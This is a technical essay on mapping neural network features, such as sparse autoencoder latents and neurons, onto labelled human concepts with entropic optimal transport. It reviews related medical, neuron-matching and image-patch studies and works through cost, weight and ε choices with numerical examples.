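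The training has a deeper circularity, because the transport term lowers the cost of whichever pairs the current plan has matched, which makes the plan more likely to match them again. Suppose that two diagnoses and two procedures occur only in admissions that include all four. The records then contain no information about which procedure belongs to which diagnosis, but the random starting embeddings will give one pairing a slightly lower cost than the other. The plan then favors that pairing, the update pulls the matched embeddings together, and after enough rounds the plan may appear to show a clear match.

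Real records are more varied than this, and other admissions can correct a bad start. Haemodialysis occurs with end-stage renal disease across many combinations of other codes, so the prediction loss will bring their embeddings together. This is evidence of an association, but it comes from co-occurrence. Training has already shaped the embeddings to lower the transport objective, so a sensible-looking plan computed from them is not an independent check on them.

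A direct test would need clinicians to review a random sample of admissions and mark which diagnoses each procedure was meant to treat. Researchers could then compare the transport plan's entries with those marks. They should also score a table of co-occurrence counts against the marks, since it might recover the renal disease and cardiac arrest examples without optimal transport.

### Related work on medical codes and reports

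*Distilled Wasserstein Learning for Word Embedding and Topic Modeling* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, used transport for a different purpose. It treated an admission as a document and its codes as words. Its plans moved the code distribution of an admission onto that of a "topic", a typical mix of codes, so a single plan could link diagnoses to other diagnoses as well as to procedures. The plans used standard entropic regularization, with ε = 0.01. The experiments covered 11,086 admissions, 56 diagnoses and 25 procedures. Top-1 recall was 13.8% when training started from Word2Vec embeddings and 12.4% when it started from scratch, compared with 13.3% for Word2Vec itself.

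Xu and colleagues also judged by eye whether their results made clinical sense, and they sometimes interpreted them generously. For example, they describe one of the eight topics as diabetes and its cardiovascular complications, but its three leading codes are for an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, a type of heart attack, and anaemia after blood loss.

More recent work has human reference data, though not for the links themselves. *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) aligns the codes of two large US health systems with a method called MASH. It covers diagnoses, medications and laboratory tests but leaves out procedures for licensing reasons. The transport plan starts by matching each shared code to itself, and a linear program then adjusts it, so there is no entropy penalty. With the published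 settings and step sizes of at most 1, those adjustments can move no more than about 1.5% of the mass. The plan therefore consists mostly of matches known in advance, from which a neural network learns to map one system's embeddings onto the other's.

Wang and colleagues checked the embeddings against labelled pairs of similar and related codes from curated medical resources. After the transport stage, a pair of similar codes scored higher than a random pair 96.7% of the time, compared with 96.1% for embeddings based on text descriptions alone. For related codes, the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%. They also used a manually curated dictionary mapping 1,897 local laboratory codes to standard ones, and had GPT-4 score the finished hierarchy. These checks assessed the embeddings or the hierarchy, not the entries of a transport plan.

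*RadOT-Eval* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing entropic plans against human judgement. It compares a machine-written radiology report with a reference report. A language model splits each report into findings, and an entropic plan with ε = 0.20 matches the findings in one to those in the other. Fixed rules set the costs, based on how well two findings agree on the condition, whether it is present or absent, the body part, and the wording. The costs are not trained to suit the plan, which avoids the circularity in the work on diagnoses and procedures.

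By design, the costs leave out some important details, such as whether a finding has improved since the last scan. If they were included, the plan might not pair "opacity, improved" with "opacity, unchanged", even though both describe the same opacity. The method matches the findings first and then scores how much the findings in each pair differ.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 held-out pairs of reports in which experts had counted the errors. The method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with total errors, 0.548 with clinically significant errors and 0.399 with insignificant ones. Most of this correlation came from the measures added after matching. The average transport cost alone had a correlation of 0.339 with total errors, lower than the 0.474 from simply counting the findings in the reference report.

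The expert counts are also little help in deciding how soft the plan should be. Liu and colleagues chose their settings on a separate set of 200 report pairs, where ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.20 got the same average correlation of 0.846. Removing the measures of how widely each finding's mass was spread lowered the correlation with total errors in the test set only from 0.715 to 0.709. The experts counted errors for each pair of reports but did not mark which findings corresponded, so even these data cannot show whether a split row reflects a real ambiguity.

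## How can a plan map a network's features onto labelled concepts?

To apply the hospital method to a neural network, we replace diagnoses with features, procedures with concepts, and the admission with a dataset of labelled inputs. The rest of the construction changes as follows:

| Part | Hospital records | Network features |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Diagnoses in one admission | All features in a layer |
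| Columns | Procedures in that admission | All concepts in a vocabulary |
| Costs | Cosine distance between trained embeddings | A score computed from fixed activations and labels |
| Row weights | Output of a trained attention network | Researcher's choice |
| Column weights | Equal | Researcher's choice |
| Entropy penalty | Fades over the proximal steps | Fixed at a chosen ε |
| Number of plans | One per admission | One for the dataset |

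The parallel does not extend to the costs. The model that Luo and colleagues trained could move a diagnosis closer to a procedure whenever the plan matched them. A network's features are fixed before the matching starts, because the aim is to describe the network as it is. The plan therefore cannot lower its own costs, which avoids the circularity in the medical work but also means that no later step will correct a bad cost table.

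Strictly, a single photograph corresponds to an admission, with its active features as rows and its labels as columns. However, the costs have to come from many photographs, because one photograph of a bird with stripes and spots doesn't show which feature belongs with which label. One plan for the whole dataset is therefore simpler than a plan for each photograph.

### The procedure

1. **Collect activations.** Run the network on a representative set of labelled inputs and store one number per feature and input. If a feature produces a map of values across an image, take the average or the maximum, as *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes. Remove features that never activate, and keep some inputs aside for checking the result.
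2. **Compute the costs.** Score every feature against every concept and turn the scores into costs, so that a better fit is cheaper.
3. **Set the weights** aᵢ for the features and bⱼ for the concepts.
4. **Choose ε.** Set it relative to the size of the costs, and pick several values.
5. **Run Sinkhorn's algorithm** until the row and column sums match the weights.
6. **Divide each row by its weight.** The result, Pᵢⱼ/aᵢ, is the share of feature i's mass that goes to concept j.
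7. **Report** the shares next to the original costs, along with the dataset, the weights, every ε and the stopping tolerance.

Some costs also need a rule for when a feature counts as active. For SAE latents, Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero. That rule works badly for neurons that are rarely at exactly zero. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) instead count a fixed fraction of the highest activations, such as the top 5%, and tune the fraction on a small set of neurons.

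There is no standard ε for this task. According to *AvAtar* (2026), transport methods for matching items across datasets typically use a small ε to approximate one-to-one matches, and over 99% of the entries in their plans are close to zero. That makes sense when each item has one true partner, but here we also want to find out how many partners each feature or concept has.

### A worked example

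Suppose two features are active on 100 images each, and the labels "striped" and "spotted" apply to 80 images each. The overlaps are:

| Feature | Striped | Spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Feature 2 | 40 | 50 |

The F1 score of a pair is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two totals. For feature 1 and "striped" it is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.667, so the cost 1 − F1 is 0.333. The full cost table is:

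| Feature | Striped | Spotted |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| Feature 2 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

With equal weights, the earlier formula for two features and two concepts applies. The extra cost of swapping the partners is D = 0.778 + 0.556 − 0.333 − 0.444 ≈ 0.556, which gives these shares:

| ε | Share to main concept | Share to other concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 6% |
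| 0.5 | 64% | 36% |

The first value of ε is the median cost divided by 9, following Cuturi's rule. The same overlaps can look like a nearly perfect match or a weak preference, depending on ε. Because the equal weights leave only one number in the plan free to vary, both features get identical shares, even though feature 2 fits its two concepts almost equally well.

### Choosing the cost

The cost determines what counts as a match:

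| Cost | What a low cost means | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − F1 | The feature is active on roughly the inputs that have the label | Labelled inputs and an activation threshold |
| 1 − correlation | The activation tends to be higher when the label is present | Labelled inputs |
| Distance between description and name | A text about the feature is close in meaning to the concept's name | A description of every feature |
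| Intervention effect, reversed | Changing the concept changes the feature, or changing the feature changes the output | Edited inputs, or access to the running network |

Scores simpler than F1 can fail to single out the right concept. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" ties with "pet" if we score each concept by the share of the neuron's active images that show it, and "dog" ties with "pet" if we use the share of the concept's images on which the neuron is active. F1 combines both shares and is highest for "pet".

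Accuracy has a different problem, because it counts images where the feature is inactive and the label doesn't apply as agreement. A feature active on 10 of 10,000 images and a label that applies to 10 others agree on 99.8% of the images, even though they never overlap. Most SAE latents are active on few inputs, so nearly every pair would look like a good match.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the labels of a well-matched concept. One test removed half the labels at random, and the other added random labels until there were twice as many. A usable score should fall in both tests. F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both. Correlation failed the second test when half the sample came from the neuron's strongest activations, so step 1 uses a representative sample.

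Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons whose function was already known, mostly in the final layers of classifiers. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every correct pair outranks every incorrect one. F1 was lower, at 0.81, probably because thresholds discard information. They warn that hidden neurons may behave differently.

Cosine similarity between activations and labels is the closest equivalent to the medical cost. It came second in that comparison, but it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Correlation avoids this because it is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the averages.

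A transport cost must do more than rank pairs correctly, because the transport problem adds costs together and their sizes affect the result. IoU, the overlap divided by the number of images with the feature, the label or both, always ranks pairs in the same order as F1, and Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the choice between them doesn't matter for comparing pairs. It does matter for transport. In the worked example, using 1 − IoU lowers the main share at ε = 0.1 from 94% to 91%. The choice can even reverse a match. If one way of pairing two features with two concepts has F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.52 and 0.5, the second has the lower total cost under 1 − F1 and the first has the lower total cost under 1 − IoU.

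F1 and correlation also treat chance overlap differently, because F1 does not depend on how many images have neither the feature nor the label. In a dataset of 200 images, a feature active on 100 and a label on 80 should overlap on 40 by chance, which is the overlap between feature 2 and "striped". Their F1 is still 0.44, but their correlation is zero. If the same counts came from 1,000 images, the chance overlap would be only 8 and the correlation would rise to 0.39, while F1 would stay the same. Correlation therefore seems the safer default when some features are active on a large part of the dataset. Correlation-based costs run from 0 to 2, so ε needs adjusting.

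F1 has another weakness when an SAE splits a concept. A latent that is active on 8 of the 80 striped images, and on no others, makes no false detections, but its cost for "striped" is 0.82, higher than feature 1's cost for "spotted". Klotz and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined several latents to match one attribute. They got the best results by selecting latents with F0.5, a version of F1 that puts more weight on avoiding false detections. If the cost is 1 − F0.5, the narrow latent's cost falls to 0.64, below feature 1's 0.79 for "spotted".

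Researchers disagree about whether activation strength should count. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that a feature can be active for several news topics but at clearly different levels for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, this separation averaged 0.37 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B and 0.65 for the latents of an SAE with about 16,000 latents. A cost based only on whether a feature is active would miss the difference and could make such a feature look ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore activation strength because they think a latent that encodes several concepts at different strengths has not separated them well enough. If a plan is meant to reveal ambiguity, it makes sense to try both kinds of cost and see which splits disappear.

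Comparing text descriptions of features and concepts avoids the need for labelled inputs. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared automatically written descriptions of about 65,000 SAE features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B with 1,448 everyday concepts. They kept pairs whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Searching for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the quality of the descriptions. Polysemantic neurons are especially difficult because a short text may cover only one of a neuron's meanings. Some visual patterns also have no good name.

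Interventions test whether a match is more than a correlation. Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird at a time, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. A researcher could score every latent against every edited attribute this way. The edited set has 2,933 image pairs but covers only 43 attributes, so a plan built from these scores would lose most of its columns. The edits are also imperfect, as reviewers in a blind check rejected 10.7% of a sample of pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

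Scores based on interventions can differ greatly from scores based on labels. For one common type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the label-based matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, while the intervention score peaked early and then fell sharply. In a large dictionary, a latent matched to a concept at low transport cost may therefore not respond to the attribute itself.

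One can also intervene on a feature and observe how the network's output changes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features whose activations fit a set of words in the input from features that make the model produce those words. Features in the first group were relatively ineffective for steering the model's text, even when they looked relevant. Output-based costs therefore measure something different from costs based on F1. It is better to compute a separate plan for each, because averaging the costs would hide the difference.

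### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they make a strong assumption. With 4,096 latents and 312 attributes, every attribute must receive the mass of about 13 latents. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute, half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. The comparison is rough because their method can reuse a latent for several attributes, but it suggests that equal weights would push many latents towards attributes they fit poorly. Equal weights also make a concept's mass depend on how finely the SAE divides it, so a concept split among ten latents has ten times the mass of a concept with one.

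Weights proportional to frequency avoid that last problem. Ten latents, each active on a different tenth of the striped images, have the same total weight as one latent active on all of them. In the worked example these weights change nothing, because the two features are equally common, and so are the two labels. But the features have 200 activations in total and the labels have 160 uses, so scaling each side to sum to 1 gives each activation less mass than each use of a label.

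This mismatch can be small for the bird photographs. Klotz and colleagues set most of their SAEs to 32 active latents per image because that is the average number of attributes. The main drawback of frequency weights is that common labels receive mass from all features. When ε is large, every row approaches the label frequencies, which could easily be mistaken for a finding about the features.

Importance weights give more mass to features that matter more in the network, for example those that change its output most when switched off. The medical model's attention weights had a similar role. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) matches patches of a single image to concepts, using maps of visually prominent regions and label statistics as guides. What would make a concept important is less clear, so a researcher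 might keep the concept weights equal.

That combination can produce misleading splits. If feature 1 in the example has a weight of 0.8, feature 2 has 0.2, and each concept has 0.5, "striped" cannot hold all of feature 1's mass, so at least 0.3 must go to "spotted". At ε = 0.1, feature 1 now sends 62% of its mass to "striped" and 38% to "spotted", compared with 94% and 6% before, although the costs are the same. Dividing by the column weights gives an even stranger result, since "spotted" gets 60% of its mass from feature 1, which fits it worse than feature 2 does.

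A researcher should repeat the calculation with different weights and distrust any split that appears under only one set of weights. They can also let some mass stay unmatched. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) does this when comparing neurons between networks, because forcing every neuron to match makes the result sensitive to noise.

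### Has anyone computed such a plan?

No published study appears to have computed an entropic plan between a network's whole feature set and a whole human vocabulary. *PLOT* (2026) computes a similar plan, but it links places in a network to the variables of an abstract causal model of a computation's steps, rather than to a vocabulary of labelled concepts.

Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, use data closer to this problem. They learned a set of directions in the embeddings of CLIP, a model of images and text, and matched them to 500 ImageNet image classes. They averaged the image embeddings of each class, measured the cosine similarity between every direction and every average, and found the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. This is optimal transport with equal weights and no entropy penalty. Because the assignment is one-to-one, it can't show that a direction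 fits two classes.

Other work uses transport for related purposes. *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026) matches an image's visual features to concepts and learns the transport cost from data, much as the medical model did. *LUCID-SAE* (2026) aligns image features with text features without labels, and *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares SAE features with one another. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) align unlabelled internal representations with a labelled set, so that the existing names can be reused for a new model.

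Klotz and colleagues have already done much of the preparation for a full plan by scoring SAE latents against all 312 bird attributes, with dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents. Their method picks latents for each attribute separately, so a latent can match any number of attributes without dividing its mass among them. Turning those scores into a plan would require choosing the weights and ε, then running Sinkhorn's algorithm on a table of about 1.3 million cells.

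## What has transport found in real networks?

Researchers have applied optimal transport to trained networks in several ways, but the studies closest to a feature–concept plan differ in what they put in the rows and columns:

| Rows | Columns | Entropy penalty | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of one network | Neurons of another network, or points in a brain scan | No | Known families of networks and known brain areas |
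| Layers of one network | Layers of another network, or brain regions | No | Prediction of held-out activity |
| Contexts that activate one SAE latent | Contexts that activate another latent | Yes | A language model and ten volunteers |
| Patches of an image | Named concepts | Yes | Boxes around parts of objects |
| Patches of an image | Words of a caption | Yes | Boxes around objects |

Named concepts appear only in the study that matches them with patches of an image, and a patch is not a feature.

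### Neurons matched with neurons

In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) asked whether two networks contain similar neurons. They showed both networks the same inputs and recorded each neuron's responses as a list of numbers. The transport cost of pairing neuron i in one network with neuron j in the other is ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖², the squared distance between their lists xᵢ and yⱼ. The method gives all neurons in a network equal weight and uses no entropy term. The soft-matching distance is the square root of the lowest total transport cost.

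If every list has mean 0 and Euclidean length 1, the squared distance between two neurons' lists equals 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. The plan with the lowest average squared distance therefore has the highest average correlation, which can serve as a similarity score.

Despite its name, soft matching pairs neurons one-to-one when two networks have the same size, and splits their mass only when the sizes differ. Khosla and Williams give an example with networks X and Y, which have three neurons each and nothing in common, and a network Z, whose six neurons match those of X and Y. If each neuron in X and Y is paired with its best match in Z, both networks look identical to Z, although they are unrelated to each other. In the transport plan, each neuron of X has a weight of 1/3, but its match in Z can receive only 1/6. The other half of its mass has to go to unrelated neurons, which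 gives a score of 0.5. That score is sensible for comparing whole networks, but half the mass in the plan is on meaningless pairs. Partial soft matching avoids this by leaving some mass unmatched.

Khosla and Williams also tested whether individual neurons matter. Rotating a network's activations turns each neuron into a mixture of the old ones but preserves the distances between inputs, so many standard similarity measures don't change. They rotated one network's activations in steps towards a random rotation and recomputed the soft-matching score at each step. The score fell steadily for image classifiers that differed in starting weights, architecture or training data. Separately trained networks therefore develop similar neurons more often than expected by chance.

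This is encouraging for anyone who wants to name neurons, because a name found in one network might also apply in another. However, two networks can share a neuron that nobody can name, and Khosla and Williams note that most hidden neurons have no meaning that people can recognise.

They also compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. Linear regression, which predicts each point in the scan from all neurons at once, rated the networks and brain pathways much the same. Soft matching, however, scored convolutional networks above transformers for the ventral stream, the pathway neuroscientists associate with recognising objects, and scored the ventral stream above two other visual pathways. This fits what the researchers expected of networks trained to recognise objects, but it doesn't test whether soft matching paired any particular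 neuron with the right partner.

A larger comparison suggests that matching neurons captures real differences between networks but has no special advantage. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) grouped 35 vision models into families by architecture and training method, then measured how well each similarity score separated the families. Separation was the gap between average within-family and between-family similarity, divided by the typical spread. Soft matching reached 3.59, compared with 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, which compares only the distances between inputs and ignores individual neurons.

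A low soft-matching score can also be misleading. Two networks may represent the same features but pack them into neurons differently, so no neuron has a close partner. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tested this in toy models by replacing neurons with SAE latents, and the alignment scores typically rose. The study found similar increases in linear regression scores for real vision networks and brains.

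### Layers matched with layers

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, extended soft matching to whole networks. Their method has three steps:

1. For each pair of layers, find the cheapest neuron-to-neuron plan, with 1 − correlation as the cost.
2. Enter the total cost of that plan in a table with one row per layer of the first network and one column per layer of the second.
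3. Solve a second transport problem on this table, giving all layers in a network equal weight.

Neither transport problem has an entropy penalty. To check the result, Shah and Khosla used the plans to predict each layer's activations from the other network's activations on held-out inputs. If a layer sends mass to several layers, its prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from those layers.

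For six pairs of language models, the predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.56 with the real activations, better in every pair than matching each layer with its single best partner. As a control, the researchers shuffled the rows of the layer plan so that layers generally got the wrong partners. The shuffled plans still beat single-partner matching in four of the six pairs and scored only 0.01 to 0.05 below the real plans. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging several layers, which cancels noise, rather than from finding the right ones.

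Shah and Khosla observe that one layer of a shallow model often spreads its mass over several neighbouring layers of a deeper one, which they take as a sign that the deeper model divides the same computation into more steps. But giving the layers within each network equal weights would force some spreading anyway. If one network has 12 layers and the other has 24, each layer of the first has a weight of 1/12 and each layer of the second can receive only 1/24, so every layer of the shallow network must send mass to at least two layers of the deeper one. The order of the matches is better evidence, because early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, which the weights don't require.

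The brain data provide a cleaner test because the correct match is known: each region should pair with the same region in another person. Shah and Khosla treated seven regions of the visual cortex as layers and matched them between four people. With seven regions on each side, the transport plan is one-to-one, and it consistently found the correct pairs. Choosing the best partner for each region separately did not, yet it predicted brain activity just as well. For one pair of people, the correlations were 0.244 with transport and 0.245 without it. A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence that the individual matches are correct.

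In vision transformers, transport predicted activations better than single-partner matching in five of ten pairs and worse in the other five. In one of those five, transport scored 0.149 and single-partner matching scored 0.417. When Shah and Khosla let the method rotate each layer before matching it, the correlations rose to between 0.58 and 0.85. They explain that the main stream of activations in a transformer has no preferred axes, so its individual neurons need not correspond to anything in another network. Rotation improves the matching by replacing neurons with mixtures of neurons, but a researcher who wants to name single units then has to name the mixtures instead. SAE latents seem a better choice of rows for such layers.

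### SAE latents compared by their contexts

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai match SAE latents between layers of a language model. Earlier methods compared decoder vectors, the directions that latents add to the reconstruction. Each layer has its own activation space, however, so directions from distant layers aren't directly comparable. Cao and colleagues instead compare the contexts in which latents are active:

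1. Find the 500 tokens in a large text sample on which a latent is most active.
2. Give each token a weight proportional to the latent's activation there, so that the weights sum to 1.
3. Represent each token by the model's activation vector at that token in one chosen layer. Every token has a vector in every layer, so this puts latents from different layers in the same space.
4. Use the lowest cost of moving one latent's weighted set of vectors onto the other's as the distance between the two latents.

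The scale of the activations makes no difference. If a latent's activations all double, the selected tokens and their weights stay the same.

To save time, Cao and colleagues shortlist the 25 candidates whose average vectors are closest to the latent's. They calculate the transport distance to each with Sinkhorn's algorithm and choose the candidate with the smallest. Each entropic plan links contexts to contexts, and only the resulting distance is used to choose the match. They don't compute a plan over the whole feature set, so several latents can have the same match, and no latent's mass is divided between candidates.

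#### When noise cannot change a match

Cao and colleagues prove a condition under which errors in the distances don't change the match. Let Δ be the gap between the true distances to the nearest and second-nearest candidates, and suppose every estimated distance is within e of its true value. If Δ > 2e, the estimated nearest candidate is the true nearest one, because errors can raise the true match's distance by at most e and lower a rival's by at most e, shrinking the gap by at most 2e.

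The same argument applies to the estimated gap, which is the only one researchers can see. If that gap is larger than 2e, the chosen candidate must be the true nearest one. Cao and colleagues suggest accepting matches with large gaps and flagging the others as unstable. The "true" distance is the one that unlimited text would give, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two latents have the same meaning.

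The condition applies to any cost table, including one between features and concepts. In the worked example with striped and spotted birds, feature 1 had costs of 0.333 and 0.778, so its best match stays the same if every error is below 0.22. Feature 2 had costs of 0.556 and 0.444, so errors of 0.06 could reverse its match. The balanced plan didn't show this difference. The theorem doesn't cover the entries of a plan, though, because an error in one feature's costs can also move mass in another feature's row.

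#### How good were the matches?

For each comparison, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 latents. A language model described each latent and its match from the text that activated each one, then rated whether the two descriptions were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches rated similar. FeatFlow and SAE Match are earlier methods that compare decoder vectors.

| Model and layers | Transport | FeatFlow | SAE Match |
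|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

Transport's advantage is large for Gemma and small for GPT-2. Its two-point lead over FeatFlow on GPT-2's neighbouring layers is weak evidence of a real difference, because the comparison used only 100 latents and the reported error ranges overlap. All the methods do much worse on distant layers. Some latents may have no counterpart there, but a nearest-neighbour rule returns a match anyway.

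Most of the improvement comes from comparing contexts rather than from transport. Cao and colleagues replaced each latent's set of vectors with a single weighted average, which removes the need for a transport plan. Averaging scored 55.2% on Gemma's layers 12 and 13, close to transport's 58.6%, and did better than transport on layers 12 and 25 (39.6% against 33.6%). Reducing each latent to its single strongest context still gave 37.6% on layers 12 and 13, nearly twice FeatFlow's score. Using 16 contexts worked about as well as using 500.

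The two methods performed almost equally on a second test, despite the large difference in judged similarity. The researchers replaced latents with their matches and measured how well the language model still predicted text. On Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the prediction loss was 2.74784 with transport and 2.74774 with FeatFlow, where lower is better.

In one experiment, Cao and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B all 100 sums of two digits from 0 to 9 and recorded each latent's activation at the equals sign, arranging the values in a ten-by-ten grid. The pattern in the grid shows what the latent tracks. For example, a latent for "the first number is 5" fills a single row. Ten volunteers then rated matches for 100 latents without knowing which method had produced each match, and they preferred the transport matches by a wide margin.

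All these latents came from one layer, where decoder vectors can be compared directly, so the older methods had no obvious disadvantage. But the volunteers compared latents with each other and did not have to choose a name from a list.

Cao and colleagues also use their distance to cluster latents with similar roles. Clustering latents before matching them to concepts could help, since it might group those that each represent part of the same concept.

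### Image patches matched with words

Two image models use entropic plans with words in the columns. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* presents the first, DOT-CBM. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from an image, then classifies the image using only those predictions. DOT-CBM divides each image into 324 patches and computes an entropic plan between the patches and the concepts. The cost is the cosine distance between the patch and concept embeddings, and the model adjusts both embeddings during training.

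Patches that stand out from the background get more weight, and concepts that often occur alongside others get slightly less. The concept weights depend on the whole dataset, so they are the same for every image. A concept such as "red wing" therefore receives the same mass whether or not the bird in the photograph has one. Its column can show where the best evidence for a red wing would be, but the column's total mass does not indicate whether the bird has one.

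The DOT-CBM paper tested the transport plan by turning each concept's column into a heat map, drawing a box around the strongest region, and comparing the boxes with ones annotators had drawn around parts such as heads and wings. On the CUB bird photographs, DOT-CBM scored 53.5 in average precision, against 45.2 for the best earlier model, and it led by 7 to 9 points on all four datasets. The earlier models had no transport plan, so their heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a separate method for tracing a prediction back to the image. The difference in scores therefore reflects the heat-map method as well as the model.

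An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the model, says more about what transport contributes. These are the average overlaps with the annotated boxes on CUB, where 1 is perfect:

| Version | Overlap |
|---|---|
| No transport | 0.41 |
| Transport with equal weights | 0.49 |
| Transport with chosen weights | 0.61 |
| Losses that push embeddings apart, no transport | 0.58 |
| Full model | 0.66 |

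Switching to transport helped, but the choice of weights helped more. When the researchers changed the background colours that had accompanied each bird species in training, accuracy was 49.7% with the patch weights and 36.9% without them. The fourth row of the table is harder to trust because its classification accuracies on four datasets are identical to those of an earlier model, CoopCBM. It may describe that model rather than a version of DOT-CBM.

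The paper's main text doesn't give a value for ε, and its ablations don't vary it, so the experiments can't show how much of the spread in a column comes from the penalty.

*LUCID-SAE* is closer to the feature problem because it trains an SAE. Gu, Gao and colleagues wanted one set of latents for both images and text. Their model has 1,536 shared latents and 4,608 private ones for details found only in images or only in text. For each captioned photograph, an entropic plan matches 196 image patches with the words of the caption. The cost is low when a patch and a word activate the same shared latents, and training uses the plan to reconstruct each side from the other.

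The plan uses ε = 0.1 and ten passes of Sinkhorn's algorithm, and Gu and colleagues report no tests of other values. With costs between 0 and 1, their convergence bound guarantees only that the error shrinks by about 0.02% per pass. Actual convergence is usually much faster, but the row and column sums may still be off after ten passes.

Gu and colleagues warn that soft plans can give diffuse matches, and they added several constraints to sharpen the matches. One makes the average image code and the average text code predict each other's activations. Another lowers the weight of words that don't fit the image as a whole. They compared heat maps with annotated boxes around objects. The highest point of the map fell inside a box 47% of the time with transport alone and 60% of the time with all the additions.

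The share of the heat map's mass inside the boxes rose only slightly, from 40.2% to 41.1%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the picture the boxes cover, since a uniform map would score that fraction. The researchers also say in one place that the map adds up each patch's transport mass over the words. Summing over every word would make the map completely flat, because all patches have equal weight, so the scores presumably come from selected words or from the shared latents' activations.

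Gu and colleagues also name latents automatically. For each term in a list, they find the image location that fits it best and assign the term to the strongest shared latent there. They then group each latent's terms by meaning and use the largest group as its label. One latent gets "traffic light", "sidewalk" and "stop sign", but also "sandwich" and "drawer". Another gets "lake" and "surfboard" along with "apple" and "knife". The researchers give no accuracy score for these labels and didn't have people rate them. The naming step doesn't use a transport plan, since it assigns each term to one latent at each location.

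### From these results to human concepts

The matching of brain regions is the best evidence that transport can recover correct matches from activity alone, but it involved only seven regions, each with exactly one counterpart. In a vocabulary of 312 bird attributes, entries overlap, and a given attribute may have no corresponding feature. The experiments on SAE latents and image patches suggest that the choice of costs and weights will matter at least as much as the decision to use transport.

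None of the studies tests whether a feature with a split row has several meanings. In soft matching and multi-level transport, differences in size can force the splits. Cao and colleagues give each latent a single partner, and the rows in DOT-CBM and *LUCID-SAE* are patches of one image. A direct test would use one table of feature–concept costs to compare entropic plans at several values of ε with a rule that matches each feature to its lowest-cost concept. People who didn't know which method produced each match could then judge whether the extra concepts in the split rows belonged there.

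## What happens to features that match no listed concept?

Some of a network's features will have no counterpart in the vocabulary. For instance, the bird attributes leave out the background, so none of them is a good match for a latent that is active for open water. A balanced plan must still assign all of that latent's mass to the listed concepts, so its row may look no different from that of a feature that fits well.

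### Why a poor fit can look like a good one

Adding a constant k to every cost in row i raises the total cost of any allowed plan by k Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ, which equals kaᵢ because the row must sum to its weight aᵢ. This increase is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest total cost stays the same. The entropy term doesn't involve the costs, so the entropic plan doesn't change either, whatever the value of ε. In Sinkhorn's algorithm, the row factor uᵢ is multiplied by exp(k/ε), which cancels the change exactly. The same argument works for columns. Peyré notes that this invariance is an obstacle to inferring costs from an observed plan.

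A row therefore depends on the differences between a feature's costs, not on how large they are. In the worked example with striped and spotted birds, feature 1 had costs of 0.333 and 0.778, and 94% of its mass went to "striped" at ε = 0.1. If both costs were 0.2 higher, its F1 scores would fall from 0.67 and 0.22 to 0.47 and 0.02, but 94% of its mass would still go to "striped".

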